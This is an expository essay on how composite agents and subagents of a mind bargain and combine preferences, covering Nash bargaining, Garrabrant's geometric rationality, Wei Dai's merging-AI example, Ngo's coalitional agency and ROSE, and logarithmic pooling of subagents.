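The updating rule gives A only what the option is worth. In a new Nash bargain, A starts from that value and also gets part of the gain from cooperating. That gain is large because B would be left with so little if they didn't cooperate. In the last row, A's advantage disappears in period 3, when the option is gone and fresh bargaining gives equal shares. A foresees this and demands nearly everything in period 2. Both would be better off with a single new bargain covering both periods.

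The difference between the two approaches is clearer when A's option is not worth taking. If the option were worth only a one-third share in each period, A would prefer to keep half, and the updating rule would leave the weights at 1:1. A new Nash bargain in period 2 would still raise A's share to about 78%.

The Nash solution can also set the initial weights, which the updating rule can then adjust. Suppose A and B bargain in period 1 over self-enforcing plans only. If the talks fail, they never cooperate, but A can still take the option if it appears. The chance of an option improves A's bargaining position from the start, so the initial weights are about 1.36:1 instead of 1:1, and A gets 58% in period 1. If the option appears, the ratio rises to 2:1. Otherwise it stays the same.

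This combination works only if refusal ends cooperation for good. Marín-Solano points out that this threat loses its credibility if the players can negotiate again after a breakdown. He therefore also examines bargains in which each breakdown lasts only a moment. The players would carry out the resulting plan, but it may leave some of them worse off than if they had never cooperated.

Firms and countries can sometimes walk away for good, but the parts of a mind keep sharing a body, so a part that refuses today's plan can probably expect more bargaining. If so, weights that reset may describe a mind better than the updating rule, which moves weights only when a part would otherwise leave. The updating rule becomes more plausible again if one part can count on the others to treat an old bargain as settled.

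## Does geometric rationality describe such composites better?

The Nash solution picks one outcome from one set of options. Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality ranks all lotteries by much the same product of members' expected utilities, so a composite can apply it to every decision it faces. Under this ranking, a member's weight falls as its expected utility rises, even if much of that utility comes from an outcome that may never happen. The composite therefore violates independence, which Garrabrant argues is justified.

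### Multiplying expected utilities

Suppose the members of a composite have utility functions U1, U2 and so on, each with values between 0 and 1, and weights p1, p2 and so on that add up to 1. Write E_L for the expected value under lottery L. The composite is geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by the score

G(L) = (E_L U1)^p1 × (E_L U2)^p2 × …

This is a weighted geometric average of the members' expected utilities. If one member has all the weight, it reduces to ordinary expected utility.

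If two members have equal weights and the prize is indivisible, giving it to either member leaves the other with 0, so the score is 0. A fair coin toss gives each an expected utility of 1/2, so the score is 1/2. The composite strictly prefers the toss to both of its possible results. Independence doesn't allow this, as Diamond's example of the two citizens showed. The ranking is still complete, transitive and continuous, and it respects unanimous indifference, so independence is the only one of Harsanyi's premises that it breaks.

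The score uses an ordinary average over outcomes, then a geometric average across members. If both averages were geometric, the composite would maximize the expected value of p1·ln U1 + p2·ln U2, which is expected utility again (as long as no utility is 0). An investor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth also maximizes expected utility, and so satisfies independence.

Member i's Pareto weight is in effect p_i divided by i's expected utility, because a small gain in that utility raises the logarithm of the score by about the gain times this ratio. If the p's are equal and zero is the utility each member gets without an agreement, this weight matches the one in the Nash bargaining solution. Multiplying a member's utilities by a positive constant doesn't affect the choice, but moving the zero can, so the ranking needs a natural zero for each member.

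### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California next week. Bob would like California much more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes. If it doesn't, they will go to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in expectation.

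As an invented example, suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights, and California is worth 4 to Alice and 10 to Bob. The scale doesn't matter, and the product of the expected utilities gives the same ranking as its square root.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 36.96 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 4 | 9 | 36 |

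The last two plans differ only in the 20% of cases where no offer comes, so independence requires the couple to rank them in the same order as the two cities. The couple ranks them in the opposite order. In a weighted sum, Atlanta beats Boston when Alice's weight is more than 1.5 times Bob's. Her weight is 1.25 times his when the couple chooses Boston outright and about 1.9 times his under the plan that includes California.

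The couple's backup plan also depends on how likely the California offer is. If the chance were below 20%, they would still plan on Boston. If it were above about 64%, they would plan on Atlanta, and in between they would choose by lottery.

It seems a trader could exploit this. Suppose the offer doesn't come, and the trader proposes to send the couple to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they compare only the two cities, they prefer Boston and pay, even though they could have planned on Boston from the start for free.

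Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse. They follow the policy they chose in advance and still count what Bob would have gained in California. Agent theorists call this being updateless. The mother in Machina's example gives Benjamin much the same answer when she refuses to toss the coin again.

But Garrabrant goes further than she did. Suppose the couple had settled on California without discussing an alternative, and then the job disappeared overnight. Garrabrant thinks they might still choose Atlanta, because they would have agreed to it if they had thought about it earlier.

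The reply works against the trader in both cases, but it is harder to apply in the second. What they would have agreed to depends on how likely the job was, and Bob now has a reason to remember it as unlikely.

### Two AIs that want to merge

Wei Dai had argued earlier that two rational AIs may agree to merge only into an agent that breaks the standard axioms. In Dai's example, one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and the other with staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or by taking half each.

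If a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success is 95% for paperclips and 94% for staples, the successor will make paperclips, and the staple AI, foreseeing this, will refuse to merge. A successor that tossed a fair coin would give each AI nearly an even chance, and both might accept that. But no expected-utility maximizer strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

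One reply is that the AIs can toss the coin before they build their successor. Both hand over their power, they toss a coin that both trust, and they then build a successor that maximizes the winner's utility function. That successor satisfies all the axioms. This seems to answer Dai's example if the AIs can hand over power irrevocably, as in secure joint construction. If they can't, the loser has no reason to accept the result.

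Even given the reply, no fixed weights would favor the toss over both paperclips and staples. With weights of 94:95, a weighted sum would be indifferent between all three, and with any other weights it would reject the toss. The coin also doesn't have to be fair. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with only a 30% chance of winning a war should accept any merger that gives it more than 30%.

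### Can the couple keep independence after all?

Some critics would preserve independence by making the couple's utility depend on whether the job offer came. Atlanta after a failed application would then be a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never any job, and the couple could value the two differently.

This isn't enough in the example. If no offer comes, the couple moves to Boston when the chance of an offer was 10%, but to Atlanta when it was 80%. "No offer came" is true both times, so the outcome would also have to include the odds. The same thing happened with the redescribed outcomes in the three-period example.

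A more practical objection is that Bob could compensate Alice. Without the offer, Bob gains 3 and Alice loses 2 if they move to Boston instead of Atlanta. If he could transfer 2.5 units of utility to her, she would have 6.5 and he 2.5, so both would be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum and make a side payment. But he made the example a decision about the rest of their lives because efficient compensation may be impossible in such a case.

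If transfers are available, the couple also goes to Boston under the geometric ranking, and the ranking affects only how much Bob pays. So it differs from a fixed sum only when the members can't easily trade what they care about, which may be common for parts of a mind.

Other critics accept the rule but object to calling it a preference. They say groups often have good reasons to use imperfect procedures, but these procedures are institutions, not preferences. They argue that Harsanyi showed only a weighted sum can count as a group's preferences, and that calling the alternative "rationality" confuses people. Garrabrant responds by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't.

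The appeal to Harsanyi is weak here because his theorem assumes independence, which is the point in dispute. But the critics are right that someone who sees the couple choose Atlanta can't tell whether they value fairness or are keeping a bargain.

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, examines why a coin toss seems attractive. People may enjoy being treated equally in public, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Someone who keeps all the standard axioms can accept each of these reasons. Peitler therefore asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and doubts that we would still give up rationality for the toss.

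The secret toss removes some of the appeal. But it gives each party the same chance of winning as a public toss, and a party will care about that chance when deciding whether to sign an agreement.

Peitler's own solution scales each party's utility so that failing to agree is worth 0 and the best available outcome is worth 1, then adds the scaled utilities. It never strictly prefers a toss, but its weights depend on the options. Without California, Alice's best option is worth 6 and Bob's is worth 5, and the rule picks Boston. With a 90% chance of California, Bob's best plan is worth 9.5, so Alice's weight rises to 1.58 times his, and the rule picks Atlanta if the offer doesn't come. (At 80%, the two cities tie.) So a rule that satisfies the axioms within each problem can still produce the couple's reversal between problems. Peitler allows this by not requiring the same preferences in every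 problem.

### Deciding again after the toss

Ex ante prioritarianism, a view in philosophy, is closely related to the geometric ranking. It applies a function with diminishing returns to each person's expected well-being and adds the results, so benefits count for more when they go to people with worse prospects. If the function is the logarithm, this gives the geometric ranking with equal weights.

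Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that every version of this view can prescribe a sequence of choices that lowers everybody's expectations. In his example, here with numbers that fit the logarithm, the couple chooses after a fair coin toss. After heads, it can give Alice and Bob 10 each, or give Alice 17 and Bob 5. After tails, it can give them 10 each, or Alice 5 and Bob 17.

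Once the coin has landed, no uncertainty remains. The equal option has a product of 100 and the unequal one has a product of 85, so the couple chooses equality both times. Before the toss, the four possible plans look like this:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal after both | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Unequal after heads only | 13.5 | 7.5 | 101.25 |
| Unequal after tails only | 7.5 | 13.5 | 101.25 |
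| Unequal after both | 11 | 11 | 121 |

Both would rather follow the last plan than the first. So a couple that reapplies the ranking after the toss ends up with a plan that is worse for each of them, judged before the toss.

The proof doesn't apply to a couple that scores the plans before the toss, picks the last one and carries it out. Gustafsson accepts that this avoids the problem but argues that it is arbitrary to judge everything from one earlier moment, because we could always have drawn a longer decision tree that started further back. If each person starts from the first choice they ever face, the problem returns when Alice decides after heads and Bob decides after tails, because each will choose equality. Starting at the beginning of time doesn't help much either, since some people might never have existed and may have had no expected well-being then.

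He also objects that the policy favours the better-off person. After heads, it gives Alice 17 and leaves Bob with 5, although the couple knows the result of the toss and cares most about whoever is worse off.

These objections have more force against a moral theory than against an agreement. If a couple made an agreement, the natural starting point is when they made it. Bob may be the worse-off party after heads, but he accepted that risk in return for an equal chance of 17. Garrabrant's couple with no actual agreement is more vulnerable to them, because nothing determines how far back to place their imaginary agreement.

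Sticking to the policy also requires commitment. If Bob can insist on the equal split after heads and Alice can insist on it after tails, they will each get 10 no matter how their composite ranks lotteries.

### If Bob can refuse Atlanta

In both Garrabrant's couple and a composite under limited commitment, a choice on one branch can depend on what could have happened on another. In the couple, Bob gets less when California falls through because he would have done well there. Under the limited-commitment updating rule, however, unrealized prospects don't lower anyone's weight. Bob's weight rises if he would otherwise leave, and what he might have had in California gives him no reason to stay.

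Suppose Bob can still leave after he learns that there is no offer. Atlanta is worth 2 to him, so if he can get more by refusing, the couple's plan has to include some chance of Boston. The table shows the best plan they can sustain, assuming that Alice never wants to leave and that Bob accepts the result of any lottery between the two cities.

| What Bob gets by refusing | Where they go without an offer | Alice expects from the plan | Bob expects from the plan |
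|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | Atlanta | 4.40 | 8.40 |
| 3 | Boston with probability 1/3 | 4.27 | 8.60 |
| 4 | Boston with probability 2/3 | 4.13 | 8.80 |
| 5 | Boston | 4.00 | 9.00 |

In the second row, Bob's prospects in California raise the ratio of Alice's weight to his to about 2:1, and his freedom to refuse lowers it to 1.5:1. If he can also leave after the lottery, they go to Boston whenever refusing is worth more than 2 to him. Fairness across branches therefore requires each party to keep a promise even after losing the prospects that made it fair.

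Geometric rationality determines how the initial weights differ between planning problems, while participation constraints determine how the effective weights change within one plan. If averages of sustainable plans are also sustainable, the plan with the highest geometric score also maximizes a weighted sum with fixed initial weights. Weights of 1.9:1 explain everything the committed couple does in the California problem, and weights of 1.25:1 explain its choice when there is no job. A composite can show both kinds of change, as when A and B used Nash bargaining to choose among self-enforcing plans.

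It may also matter whether a member cares about other branches. In *respecting your local preferences*, Garrabrant describes a part of the self that wants to play video games in this world and cares little about what happens in others. Before learning which world it was in, this part would rather have fewer games spread equally across possible futures than more games concentrated in a few of them.

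If Bob's wish to live in Boston is like this, a good life in California does not compensate the Bob who never gets the offer. We could treat the Bob with the offer and the Bob without it as two members, do the same for Alice, and weight each by the probability of that branch. Under the geometric ranking, the couple would then move to Boston if no offer came, just as they would if there had never been a job. A member that cares only about its own branch would also be the most likely to refuse Atlanta.

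### Procedures that members have reason to follow

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher influenced by Garrabrant, has tried to address broken promises more directly. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another, and asks what could bind them to their agreements without outside enforcement. Ngo's tentative answer is symmetry: if I break my past self's commitments, my future self may break mine. All the selves benefit from self-trust, so many agents might settle on keeping their word. Ngo calls this speculative, and it does little to explain why a subagent would keep its word when it expects to gain more from one breach than it would lose in trust.

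In 2025, Ngo proposed that subagents should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. They can't foresee every situation they will face, and they can lie about their utilities, so they need procedures under which each subagent does best by being honest. The simplest example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. For a whole mind, Ngo suggests prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for the right to carry out plans, and votes on values.

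Such procedures can be wasteful. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes only chocolate and Bob likes only vanilla. If Alice doesn't know what Bob likes, she will cut the cake so that both pieces contain the same amount of chocolate. Each may then get half of what they wanted, although a different cut would have given them both all of it. Critics point out that any efficient merger maximizes some weighted sum, so the subagents should agree on one such sum. Ngo replies that this often means giving somebody dictatorial power and trusting them to keep caring about everyone else.

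That reply fits the problem of limited commitment well, but a procedure that makes subagents honest may not keep them in the group. Ngo mentions a voting rule that draws one ballot at random and enacts that voter's choice. Nobody gains by lying on their ballot, but subagents who lose the draw may still want to leave. The subagents would need a procedure that satisfies participation constraints after the result is known as well as before.

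Ngo also sees a possible link to the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, a rule for dividing gains in games where players can pay each other. Suppose Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. Bob's favorite action is worth $41 to him. Under ROSE, he takes the action with the highest total value for both of them, and Alice pays him enough to bring his total to $41.01. If he also had a button that hurt Alice but not him, the payment would stay the same. When both players can act, the rule averages over who has the initiative.

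Using ROSE instead of Nash bargaining would make some composites harder to extort. If Alice and Bob have linear utility, divide one unit and each get 0 without a deal, both methods give them half each. If Alice would instead get −0.5 without a deal, Nash gives her only a quarter, while ROSE still gives her half. But even under ROSE, a player can still gain by threatening to spoil only the responses that don't favour them.

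It also doesn't remove the need for commitment. If a baker has already baked a loaf that he can only sell to Alice or throw away, ROSE gives him one cent. That wouldn't cover a dollar's worth of ingredients, so he would need her to promise to pay at least a dollar before he bakes.

The link between ROSE and geometric rationality seems loose. Ngo later said that both give up independence, but *Coalitional agency* more carefully describes the condition ROSE gives up, that having an extra action never hurts a player, as only "somewhat analogous" to independence. ROSE values also add up across separate games, which doesn't lead to anything like the Atlanta reversal, because players who can pay each other expect the same payoff whether they settle before or after a coin decides which game they play.

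Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* borrows an argument from Garrabrant to show that economies, a more familiar kind of composite, violate independence. People who care a lot about a possible event may spend money preparing for it. If it doesn't happen, they have less money and influence than if they hadn't prepared, which changes what the economy produces. Yet economies become better at achieving things over time. Salamon calls them only a possible example of a stable alternative to expected-utility maximization, because she doesn't know of any mathematics that explains how an economy could protect itself against thieves or invaders. She also doesn't know of any that explains how an expected-utility maximizer could stop new goals from taking over parts of it.

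An economy has an advantage over Alice and Bob here. Someone who buys sandbags pays before knowing whether the flood will come, and can't take the money back if it doesn't. Bob has to move to Atlanta only after he has lost his chance of California, when he has the most reason to refuse.

### Averaging probabilities instead of utilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo also use geometric averages in their theory of AI systems, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the agent predicts and what it tends to bring about. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A composite combines its members' distributions by logarithmic pooling, which raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's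 weight, multiplies the results, and rescales these products to add up to 1 across all outcomes.

A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose two subagents with equal weights both favour the museum, but one also slightly likes writing and the other slightly likes climbing.

| | Write | Climb | Museum | Expected utility |
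|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 alone | 9% | 1% | 90% | −0.358 |
| Subagent 2 alone | 1% | 9% | 90% | −0.358 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | −0.318 for each |
| Ordinary average | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.445 for each |

The logarithmic pool helps both subagents because it puts more probability on what they agree about. Lee and colleagues prove that such pools can benefit every member if there are at least three outcomes. With only two outcomes, two members who disagree can't both gain. An ordinary average, which they compare to picking a dictator at random, can never make some members better off without making others worse off, however many outcomes there are.

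The test for joining resembles a participation constraint, with a member's own distribution as its outside option. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the composite's utility is a sum of its members' utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and so differs from Garrabrant's ranking. The composite departs from expected-utility theory in how it acts. It chooses outcomes at random, favouring those with higher utility, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would go to the museum every time.

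*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) justifies random choice of this kind by applying the independence axiom only to lotteries that the environment sets. The agent can then value spreading its own choices over several actions without violating it. A similar restriction might let a composite prefer its own coin toss to either result. Alice and Bob would still violate the axiom, because the environment sets the chance of a job offer.

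Lee and colleagues also consider members that are themselves composites. Replacing such a member with its parts, suitably weighted, leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. But the member can gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. For example, Alice and Bob might do better as a couple by joining a larger group that leaves Bob worse off. If Bob can leave without Alice, he may do so even though the couple agreed to join.
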